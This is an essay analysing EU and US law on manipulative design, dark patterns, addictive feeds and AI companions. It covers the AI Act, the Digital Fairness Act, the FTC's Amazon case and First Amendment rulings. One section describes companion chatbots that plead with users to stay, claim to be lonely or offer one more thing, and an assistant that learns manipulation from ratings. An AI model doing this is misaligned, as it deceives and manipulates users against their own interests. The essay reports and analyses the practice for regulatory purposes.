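The European Union chose a broad standard for artificial intelligence. Its AI Act has prohibited two kinds of harmful manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The first clause of *Article 5* covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The Act does not define these terms. The European Commission interpreted them in guidelines in February 2025, but only courts can give a binding interpretation. The guidelines' example of a visual subliminal message, as reported by the European Audiovisual Observatory, resembles James Vicary's cinema trick: an image or text is flashed during a video too briefly for the conscious mind to register.

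In the Act's preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 29*, the word "manipulative" covers both techniques that people do not notice and techniques that they notice but cannot resist. The drafters therefore did not adopt Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation has to be hidden.

The system must also have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. The effect is enough, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out, so an authority does not have to prove that the company intended it. Some commentators say that it does, but that was true of the Commission's first draft in 2021, which covered only techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. The final text still has the word "purposefully" before "manipulative", but under the guidelines this depends on what the technique objectively aims to do. The guidelines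 accept that a system can learn to manipulate from its training data or from users' feedback without anyone wanting it to. The ban could therefore apply to Barnes's assistant that learns from customers' ratings.

The EU AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. An experiment can show that a technique changed people's decisions, but not that it impaired their ability to decide.

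Finally, the practice must cause significant harm or be "reasonably likely" to do so, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. An authority therefore does not have to wait for a victim. The preamble mentions important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but there is no set threshold. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, calls significant harm an ambiguous term. The problem is especially awkward for disinformation, which he studied, because a false belief about a politician may not harm the person who holds it.

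The second clause of Article 5 concerns systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. It would apply to a system that finds people deep in debt and offers them ruinous loans in plain language. The guidelines exclude loneliness because people in any social or economic position can be lonely. A company that exploits loneliness might still break the first clause.

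Each condition protects some honest persuaders, and the preamble adds that ordinary advertising is not manipulation as long as it complies with other laws. But an authority has to prove all the conditions. If it had a 70% chance of proving each of three contested points (the technique, the impaired decision and the harm), and the three were independent, its chance of proving all of them would be 0.7³, or about 34%. The same evidence might support more than one point, so the chance could be higher.

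Critics attacked the ban while it was still a draft. The legal scholar Tegan Cohen argued in 2023 that it would fail to achieve its objectives. Legislators answered part of the criticism by removing the need for intent, adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to subliminal ones, and covering harms beyond physical and psychological injury. Mark Leiser, who writes about technology law, has pointed out that deceptive design can lie in a system's architecture as well as in its interface. Deception in the architecture is harder to inspect, because what a model has learned about which appeals work on whom is not visible on the screen the way a misleading button is.

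The ban's scope also depends on what "subliminal" means. If it means only stimuli that nobody can perceive, the ban covers a technique once said to increase popcorn sales, though this was never shown. Some critics of the draft wanted the word to include any influence where people are unlikely to notice the attempt, how it works or what it does to them. That definition would include the feeds and chatbots that worry people today. It would also include slow music in a supermarket, which would escape the ban only because of the requirement of significant harm.

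No authority seems to have fined anyone under either clause by early December 2026. The threat of a fine may have kept the worst systems off the market, or authorities may not know how to prove a case. Denemark adds that the Act does not class subliminal systems as high-risk, the category that carries duties such as risk management. A system that falls just short of the ban can therefore escape those duties too.

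The Digital Services Act of 2022, which governs online intermediaries, contains a broader ban with fewer conditions. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free and informed decisions, and it does not mention harm. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for selling the blue checkmarks that used to mark accounts it had verified. So authorities can enforce a general ban, at least when the deception is plain. But Article 25 does not apply to practices already covered by the law on unfair commercial practices or on data protection. It also applies only to platforms, not to an ordinary shop's website.

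### The Digital Fairness Act's blacklist

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* to close that gap. The Act would repeal the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and move its contents into a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state and replace 27 national versions.

The proposal combines a general ban with a list. Under Article 10, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, no trader may run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to distort their economic behaviour. An annex then names practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) revealed the list two days before publication. According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, the ten practices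 in the leaked draft were:

- making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up
- hiding prices or the terms of automatic renewal
- wrongly suggesting that the customer has no alternative
- making false or unfounded claims about how scarce or popular a product is
- repeating scarcity warnings during checkout
- preselecting options that add products or quantities
- presenting refusal as the wrong choice
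- continually pressing people to change a choice they have made
- using confusing double negatives
- sending fake notifications that suggest somebody has contacted the user

Officials who find one of the listed practices need neither proof that it harmed anyone nor a theory of manipulation. Confirmshaming, which presents refusal as the wrong choice, would be illegal whether or not it counts as manipulation. Several listed practices, such as obstruction and confusing questions, match tricks that worked in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments.

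Lists of banned practices still contain some vague words. Someone must decide how much harder cancelling has to be before it is "disproportionately" harder, and how many reminders amount to continual pressure. But a judge can answer those questions by counting clicks and messages, without assessing a customer's state of mind.

The usual objection to a list is that companies will invent a trick that is not on it. Albert, Sax and Helberger argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, which suggests that new ones will keep coming. Under Article 10, the Commission could respond by adding practices through a delegated act, which amends parts of a law without new legislation. Parliament or the governments of the member states could still block an addition. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over this power, because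 the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a new absolute prohibition may be one of them. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the power to the rest of the blacklist, which also covers offline conduct.

Opinions differ on whether the list is needed. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry association, argued before the proposal that the problems came from weak enforcement, not gaps in the law. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design already. She says it spread anyway because regulators had to establish unfairness through complicated legal assessments. If she is right, a list would itself help enforcement.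 *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs (SVRV), makes the related point that general clauses give neither consumers nor companies enough certainty.

### Addictive design and the off switch

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the Digital Fairness Act and a recent proposal on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain interactions with AI, but does not ban them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that services would have to let users turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or that foreseeably do so.

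The think tank ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a "made-up category". It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a test based on "excessive" use might apply equally to books and television. It predicts arbitrary enforcement. The objection to "excessive" is sound, since enforcers will disagree about how much use is too much. The lack of a diagnosis matters less, because a feature can keep people online longer than they meant to stay without making them ill. A regulator could ask users how long they intend to spend online, then compare their answers with the time they actually spend with the feature on and with it off.

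Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the rule is too weak, because users have to find the setting that turns the features off. The Commission considered making companies turn such features off by default, but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Yet 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in its consultation preferred an opt-in system. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), from the European federation of consumer groups, had also asked for features to be off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the privacy law.

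The default matters because users are more likely to notice when a feature they want is off than when one they would be better off without is on. Suppose autoplay is on by default, and 60 of every 100 users would be better off without it, but only 10 of them ever look for the switch. The other 50 may never connect their late nights with a setting. If autoplay were off by default, the 40 who want it would notice the first time a video ended and the next one didn't start.

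The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. The old directive referred to age, credulity and mental or physical infirmity. The new text adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome this because it recognises that anyone can become vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that being vulnerable is no longer enough to qualify. Companies can detect and adapt to tiredness or loneliness, but ordinary cases of either may not be serious enough to meet the test.

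The Commission estimates that the new rules would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of their time. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese report on the leaked draft, puts the continuing cost to companies at €678 million a year, about a twentieth of that. The cost figure leaves out the value of any useful features that companies would drop. The savings estimate depends heavily on what an hour of scrolling is worth to the user.

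The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and Eastmoney reports that Germany would rather amend the existing directive. The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. The Digital Services Act took almost two years from proposal to adoption. At the same pace, the Digital Fairness Act would not apply until late 2029.

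### Suing one company at a time

The United States has no general ban on manipulation and relies mainly on individual cases. The largest so far concerned Amazon Prime, a subscription for fast delivery and other services. In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that the company had enrolled millions of people without their consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. Customers had to go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel online. Amazon internally called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

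The FTC used Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. The 2010 law applies to subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. The seller must disclose the important terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC can prove a breach without defining manipulation or identifying which bias the design exploited.

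In September 2025, shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking some customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. The company settled within days of the trial starting, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

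A lawsuit lets an agency see a company's internal documents, which neither a ban nor a list does automatically. In this case, the documents described unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". Such documents can show that a company knew what its design did, and they are one answer to Harris's complaint that only the companies hold the evidence.

The method is slow, however. The FTC's case against Amazon took 27 months, and the refunds covered people who had signed up as early as 2019. In Europe, Amazon agreed in July 2022 to let customers cancel Prime in two clicks, after consumer groups complained and authorities negotiated with the company under the 2005 directive. European officials obtained this change almost a year before the FTC sued, but without refunds close to the American scale.

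A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. Amazon's competitors can learn from the case, but it did not produce a final judgment on which designs are unlawful. In 2024 the FTC tried to require all sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis.

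The penalty was also small for a company of Amazon's size. The full $2.5 billion was about 0.4% of its worldwide sales in 2024, whereas the 6% maximum in the Digital Fairness Act would have been about $38 billion. European authorities rarely impose the maximum, but the threat could make a company settle sooner.

### A chatbot that pleads with its user to stay

In a hypothetical case, a man tells his AI companion each night that he is going to bed. The companion begs him not to leave and says it will be lonely, so he stays another ten minutes. De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps often reply like this. The table shows what an authority would have to prove if the man is an adult.

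| Rule | What an authority must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, first clause | A manipulative technique, an impaired decision, and actual or likely significant harm | Probably lawful unless users come to serious harm |
| Digital Fairness Act, general ban (proposed) | An interface likely to manipulate users or distort their economic behaviour | Probably unlawful |
| Digital Fairness Act, blacklist (proposed) | Continual pressure to change a choice already made | Unlawful if the companion keeps asking |
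| Digital Fairness Act, addictive design (proposed) | A feature that foreseeably encourages compulsive use, with no way to turn it off | Probably lawful if there is a switch |
| FTC Act | A misleading claim that matters to users, or substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid | Doubtful unless users lose money or suffer serious harm |

Under the AI Act, the hardest thing to prove is significant harm. Ten minutes a night adds up to about 61 hours a year, some of it lost sleep, but few courts would call a single late evening significant harm. The guidelines give the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. A regulator would therefore have a good case if the pleading were part of a pattern that left users isolated or in crisis, but a weak one if it could show only the extra ten minutes.

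The general ban in the Digital Fairness Act does not require significant harm. It does refer to economic behaviour, and the man may be using a free app, but the drafters state that continuing to use a service can itself be a commercial decision. A company could still argue that the "interface" is only the screen around the conversation and does not include the companion's words. The provision on addictive design mentions interactions with AI, which suggests that the drafters did not see it that way.

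The blacklist probably would not cover a single plea, because one request is not continual pressure. In a position paper, EDRi (2026) had asked for a ban on "emotionally manipulative framing designed to pressure or distort decision-making". That would have covered the pleading, but it would also have required judges to decide which emotional appeals are manipulative. A list is supposed to avoid that question. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* also proposed a grey list of borderline tactics that would be presumed unfair unless the company proved otherwise. Pleading would fit on such a list, because a company could defend a companion that keeps a suicidal user talking until help arrives.

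If the app had an off switch for simulated relationships, it would probably comply with the rule on addictive design. Domínguez de Olazábal wants legislators to make clear that such a switch is no defence to a charge of manipulation. Otherwise, the company could defend itself by pointing to a setting the man has never opened.

In the United States, the FTC could call the companion's claim to be lonely deceptive, since software has not been shown to feel lonely. The company would reply that its customers know they are talking to a machine. If the FTC called the practice unfair, the company would object that the man could close the app. Under the agency's policy, a small harm to many people can count as substantial, but emotional distress alone usually does not. The case would be much stronger if the companion had pleaded with him to renew a paid subscription.

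Injured users have other legal options. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a complaint to the FTC, all within 14 months. California's SB 243 also lets people sue companion companies without waiting for a regulator. These options mostly help after something terrible has happened and are little use to a man who keeps going to bed late.

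The answer changes if the user is 14, because the AI Act's second clause lists age as a vulnerability, although the authority would still have to show significant harm. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would require companions accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes how hard it is to tell dependency from the attachment that makes a companion comforting. He gives the example of a bot that acts upset when a child leaves, which he places in the grey area where regular use turns into reliance. The provider would have to assess the risk before release, even though dependency may take months to develop and each message may look harmless.

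A narrower rule would be easier to apply. The Commission could use its new power to blacklist any reply that asks a user to stay after he has said goodbye, with an exception for emergencies. A regulator could check an app in an afternoon by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' test of goodbyes. But the rule would have to cover pleading and also the tactic that worked best in their experiments, which was to offer the user one more thing. And a companion app that never mentions the goodbye could still keep its user up until two in the morning because he enjoys its company. The blacklist could not prohibit that without prohibiting the product, so a regulator who thought it harmful would have to rely on a general ban and prove the harm.

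## Free speech and who must prove harm

A ban on companion apps that beg users to stay would prohibit particular words, so in the United States a company could challenge it under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The court would first decide whether to treat the ban as a restriction on speech or as ordinary product regulation. That decision matters because it determines who has the burden of proof, and the side with the burden usually loses when the evidence is poor. For a speech restriction, the state would have to prove that the words do serious harm. For product regulation, the company would have to show that the ban had no reasonable basis.

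### Violent video games

In 2005 California banned the sale and rental of violent video games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. The law covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault an image of a human being, if the games also appealed to a morbid interest and had no serious value for minors. Parents could still buy them for their children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), seven of the nine US Supreme Court justices voted to strike the law down.

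California relied mainly on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few others. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Other studies reported that children felt more aggressive or made louder noises for a few minutes afterward. Anderson had testified in a similar case that the effects were about as large as those of television violence. He also admitted that researchers had found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny or looked at a picture of a gun.

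Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, objected that nearly all the research showed correlation, not causation, and that any effects were small. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link, but argued that its legislature could predict one from the competing studies. Scalia replied that the precedent for such predictions involved a law that did not target the content of speech. He wrote that a state that restricts content "bears the risk of uncertainty", so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

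The law was also poorly suited to its purpose. It did not cover violent cartoons, and it let a child have the games if one parent, or even an aunt, agreed. The industry's voluntary age ratings already kept most under-17s from buying games it considered unsuitable for them. By 2009 only about 20% could buy them, and Scalia did not think the remaining gap was serious enough to justify restricting speech.

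This reasoning conflicts with the earlier case for acting when *p* × *e* × *H* > *C*. A practice with a one in ten chance of doing enormous harm can pass that test. Under the Supreme Court's approach, a state that restricts content cannot make up for a low *p* with a high *H*, because it must first show that the problem is real. Scalia also repeated that legislatures may not remove protection from a kind of speech by weighing its value against the harm it does to society. Legislators can still use the calculation to decide what would be wise, but it would do little to help them defend a restriction in court.

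Justice Stephen Breyer dissented and compiled two lists of studies, one for each side. Some of the studies supporting California had followed young people over time and found that more violent gaming led to more aggression. Six medical and psychological associations had also warned in 2000 that violent games might affect children more severely than television.

Breyer admitted that, like most judges, he lacked the expertise to say who was right. He saw this as a reason to defer to the elected legislature, especially since the law only stopped children from buying the games without an adult's help. Scalia concluded instead that a judge who cannot tell whether the state's studies are right cannot find that the state has proved its case.

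Justice Samuel Alito voted to strike down the law because of its imprecise wording, but he thought the majority had been too quick to treat games like older media. He warned that the effects of a new technology may become clear only with time, and that legislators may be better placed than judges to assess them.

The science has since moved somewhat towards Scalia's view. In 2020 the American Psychological Association, whose earlier resolution Breyer had quoted, reported a small but reliable link between violent games and aggression such as yelling and pushing. It found too little evidence to link the games to actual violence.

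### How closely courts examine a law

Not every law has to meet the standard that California failed to meet. The table gives a simplified version of the main tests.

| Test | Laws it applies to | What someone must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Ordinary business regulation | The challenger must show that no reasonable legislator could have expected the law to help |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Limits on speech that ignore its message | The state must show an important purpose and restrict little more speech than it needs to |
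| *Central Hudson* | Limits on truthful advertising | The state must show a substantial purpose, and that the law directly serves it without going much too far |
| Strict scrutiny | Limits on what speech says | The state must prove a compelling need and use the least restrictive means |

The First Amendment test for restrictions on advertising comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. Misleading advertisements get no protection under this test, so a state can ban fake countdown timers without proving that they harmed anyone.

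The state needs some evidence to restrict truthful advertising, though less than it needs to restrict violent video games. In 1993 the Court struck down Florida's ban on accountants approaching potential business clients in person, because the state had offered no studies or anecdotes showing that the practice did harm. Two years later the Court let Florida bar lawyers from writing to accident victims and their families for 30 days after an accident. This time the state's bar association had surveyed the public and collected complaints, although the dissenting justices pointed out that it had not explained how it did the survey.

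These precedents would help a state defend most rules on checkout screens. They would do little to help it defend rules on a political chatbot, which is not selling anything, or on most of what an AI companion says.

### Is a personalised feed speech?

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, restricts "addictive feeds", which it defines as feeds that select or rank users' posts based on data about the person viewing them. A platform may not show one to a user it knows to be under 18 unless a parent consents. Parents must be able to limit the time their child spends on these feeds, and the default limit is one hour a day. The law does not cover posts that a child has expressly asked to see.

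New York passed a similar law in the same year. Its main duties do not take effect until 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules. She published a draft of them in September 2025.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, was the first to challenge the California law. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the state in court, reports in *Judge Allows California Regulation of Addictive Feeds to Go Into Effect* (2024) that Judge Edward Davila let the rule on feeds stand but blocked limits on notifications. According to the Washington Examiner's *Federal court partially blocks California law requiring social media age verification*, one problem with the limits was that other apps, such as ESPN's, could still send notifications during the restricted hours. Davila also blocked a requirement that platforms disclose how many minors used them.

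On appeal, Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that judges would have to examine each company's feed separately. The court split on two other rules in the law. JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025) reports that it upheld, under intermediate scrutiny, a rule making minors' accounts private by default. Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing ‘Addictive’ Social Media Feeds* reports that it blocked a rule hiding like counts from minors by default, because it considered the rule a restriction on content and not the least restrictive option. Both rules change a default setting, so a court may treat a rule as a restriction on content even if lawmakers call it a design rule.

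Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, but failed to win preliminary injunctions on 5 August 2026. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) rejects their argument that their feeds carry a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Meta's software, for example, estimates the probability that a user will like a post, comment on it or finish watching a video, and combines the estimates into a single score. Davila called the result a mirror that shows users their own perceived interests. A feed full of cat videos reflects the user's predicted interest in them, not the opinions of the company's leaders.

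Davila contrasted this with a platform's rules against hate speech or nudity, which people write to express a view about what is acceptable. SB 976 does not affect those rules. The Supreme Court had protected such choices about content in 2024, but left open whether the same protection applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave.

Because Davila found that the feeds were not expressive, he did not have to decide whether California had proved they were harmful. The legislature had relied on findings that about 95% of 13- to 17-year-olds use social media and more than a third report using it constantly. It also cited a US Surgeon General's report that raised concerns about sleep, depression and self-harm. None of this evidence isolates the effect of personalised ranking, so it would be weak under strict scrutiny.

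Oddly, the distinction gives a company less protection the less it cares about what its feed contains. A platform could try to regain protection by giving educational videos a small boost, which would express a preference without making the feed much less compelling. Under Klenk's definition, a similar indifference in the persuader makes an influence manipulative.

The companies also relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, which the Supreme Court decided four days before the video game case. Vermont had stopped drug companies from using records of what each doctor prescribed to tailor their sales pitches. The Court struck the law down and said that a state may not suppress speech for being too persuasive. Davila replied that the drug companies had a message to tailor, whereas a personalised feed could contain anything. If he is right, California can restrict personalised feeds for children, but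 *Sorrell* would still be a serious obstacle to Harris's idea of banning microtargeted advertising.

Users have speech rights too. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) describes a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups argue that the law keeps teenagers from seeing what other people have posted. Davila had answered that they can still search for it. But searching only helps teenagers who know what to look for, and some would never think to search for a support group. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) likewise objects that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently.

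Davila noted that further evidence could change the result. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that in late August he refused to suspend the law during the companies' appeal. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) quotes the state's October brief, which called the feeds "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children. If the Ninth Circuit decides that feeds are speech after all, California may have to prove those claims.

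### The addiction trials

Injured users have sued over many of the same features. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of a young woman who said their services had harmed her as a child. EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* reports more than 2,000 plaintiffs with similar claims, including teenagers, school districts and states. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) notes that a New Mexico jury had returned a verdict against Meta the day before the Los Angeles verdict.

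In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies' request to set aside the Los Angeles verdict, which they had based partly on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. According to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), she held that Section 230 does not cover the companies' design choices, and noted that the jury had been told repeatedly not to consider content. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features caused the woman's harms, including addiction, regardless of what the woman viewed. Kuhl made a similar finding about YouTube.

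"Substantial evidence" here means that a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, not that the judge has settled the scientific question. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

A jury also answers a different question from a legislature. It has to decide whether the design probably contributed to one person's illness. Suppose a feature multiplies the rate of depression by *R* and prevents no cases. The share of depressed users who would have been well without it is

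(*R* − 1) / *R*

If the feature raises the rate from 10% to 15%, *R* is 1.5 and the share is one third. A plaintiff with only these averages would lose, because her depression probably had another cause. To win, she would need evidence about herself, such as medical records that show when her symptoms began. Yet a platform with a million such users would have caused 50,000 extra cases. A legislature can act on the averages alone, but under strict scrutiny it would have to prove them.

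Federal courts have let similar claims proceed. Claims Journal (2023) reported that a judge in Oakland had rejected the First Amendment and Section 230 as defences to hundreds of lawsuits, but dismissed some claims. In a separate case brought by state attorneys general, Meta failed in June 2026 to win without a trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026).

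Even some critics of Meta dislike the verdicts. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns people to think about what they are celebrating. One difficulty is that design and content work together. Nobody would get hooked on an endless feed of blank pages, so a jury that ignores content has to consider the feature without what made it attractive.

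*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that if a feature loses Section 230 protection because it is the company's own work, it should arguably count as the company's own speech under the First Amendment. After Davila's order, platforms may get neither protection.

### Companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires operators to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California requires these reminders, along with a suggestion to take a break, only for users the operator knows are minors. Legislators relied mainly on reports of teenagers who had died after long conversations with chatbots, not on experimental trials.

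These laws barely address persuasion. An early draft of SB 243 would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, which can encourage compulsive use, but legislators removed the restriction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on companion chatbots for children because he feared it would amount to a total ban.

It is still unclear whether a chatbot's replies are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, and the parties later settled. Davila's reasoning would not transfer easily to companion chatbots, because a companion produces its own sentences instead of choosing among other people's posts. A company that instructs its companion to plead with users has also decided what kind of thing the companion should say.

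The randomised experiments by De Freitas and colleagues showed that pleading replies caused people to stay in a conversation. If a court applied strict scrutiny to a ban on such replies, this proof of causation would make the experiments stronger evidence in one respect than California's video game studies. But an extra minute or so of conversation is not a serious harm, so a state would need evidence that months of such replies made users lose sleep, money or friendships.

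### How Europe treats uncertainty

The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows governments to restrict it where "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as protecting health or other people's rights. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments more freedom to restrict commercial expression than political debate.

Scientific uncertainty defeated California in the video game case, but it helped the European legislature in a 2015 case about mineral water. A French company wanted to advertise its water as low in salt. The water contained little table salt but a lot of sodium from bicarbonate, and EU rules counted all the sodium. The company argued that only the sodium in table salt had been shown to raise blood pressure. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the rules, reasoning that when studies are inconclusive but a real risk to health remains, the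 precautionary principle can justify restrictive measures.

European judges require an assessment of the available science and a restriction proportionate to the risk, so a purely hypothetical danger is not enough to justify one. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would probably survive a challenge much more easily in these courts than in American ones, at least where it applies to selling. But this approach also lets governments suppress true and useful statements. If the French company was right about bicarbonate, the rules kept its customers from learning something relevant to their health.

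### A right to freedom of thought

Some lawyers think courts protect the speaker and neglect the listener's mind. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees both freedom of thought and freedom of expression, but lets governments limit only expression. Susie Alegre, a British human rights lawyer, argues that freedom of thought should include a right not to have one's thoughts manipulated. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, suggested that improperly altering people's thoughts could violate this freedom, depending on factors such as whether they had consented, whether the influence was hidden and how unequal the parties were.

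The argument has some force even within free speech theory. One reason to protect speech is that people should be able to hear different views and make up their own minds. A technique that prevents them from doing so has a weaker claim to protection than an argument they can consider and reject.

But a right that allows no exceptions needs a precise definition, and there is no agreed definition of manipulation. If the definition covered every appeal to emotion, charities would routinely violate the right, and a minister could cite it to block a foreign news site. The platforms cited *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) against SB 976. In that case, the Supreme Court protected a man's right to keep obscene films at home, partly because it did not want the government controlling what people think.

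The right can also support either side of the same case. A girl whose feed keeps her scrolling past midnight could say the platform is interfering with her mind, but if the state switches the feed off, she could say the state is interfering with what she may discover and think about. In the United States, she could bring only the complaint against the state under the Constitution, because the First Amendment binds the government and not private companies.

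Freedom of thought might work better as a narrower argument, which legislators could use to prohibit specific techniques, such as messages shown too briefly to notice, whatever the messages say. This would give officials no power to judge ideas, and it resembles Sunstein's advice to start with the most egregious practices.

### Which rules survive

American courts are least likely to uphold rules on content. Rules against deceptive sales claims are the main exception. A state probably could not stop a political chatbot from appealing to fear, because an official would have to read its arguments to enforce the rule, and the evidence of lasting harm is weak. Arkansas has tried to define forbidden features by their effects. One of its laws, which NetChoice is challenging, would prohibit algorithms or designs that could "cause" a user to develop an eating disorder, buy drugs or become addicted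 to social media, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). A platform could hardly predict which video would have such an effect on which user.

Disclosure rules survive free speech challenges more easily when the required statement is factual and undisputed. "You are talking to an AI" qualifies, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that almost everyone already knew this, so the legally safest disclosures may be among the least useful. Minnesota's warning about social media and mental health is more vulnerable because the science is contested. Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group* reports NetChoice's argument that the label turns companies into "mouthpieces" for the state.

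Rules for children have done much better in court in 2026 than the video game case would suggest. In June the federal appeals court for Ohio sided with the state on its law restricting minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, complains that the court's opinion opens with horror stories and leaves out substantial evidence that the picture is more complicated. In October another appeals court found Florida's restrictions likely constitutional, according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026). The judges observed that Truth Social was as likely to be affected as Instagram, which suggests they did not think the law favoured a political side. The Supreme Court had already moved in this direction in 2025, when it applied only intermediate scrutiny to Texas's age checks for pornography sites.

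Courts can uphold design rules on modest evidence if the rules are precise and apply regardless of the message. They can reject a vague rule without considering the evidence. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit kept the ban on dark patterns in another Californian children's law blocked because it was too vague. The law forbade designs that lead children to do something "materially detrimental" to their wellbeing, which left companies to guess what would count. A list like the one in the Digital Fairness Act would largely avoid this problem.

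California has since gone further with AB 1709, which prohibits addictive feeds and other addictive features for minors. Meta, Google and TikTok sued on 4 November 2026, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*.

A state that wanted to stop companion apps from delaying users who want to leave could use the same approach. It could require a button that ends the conversation at once and blocks further messages until the user comes back, rather than ban pleas to stay. Officials could check the button without reading the conversation. The rule would not help a user who says goodbye in the chat without pressing the button, which is the situation De Freitas and colleagues studied.
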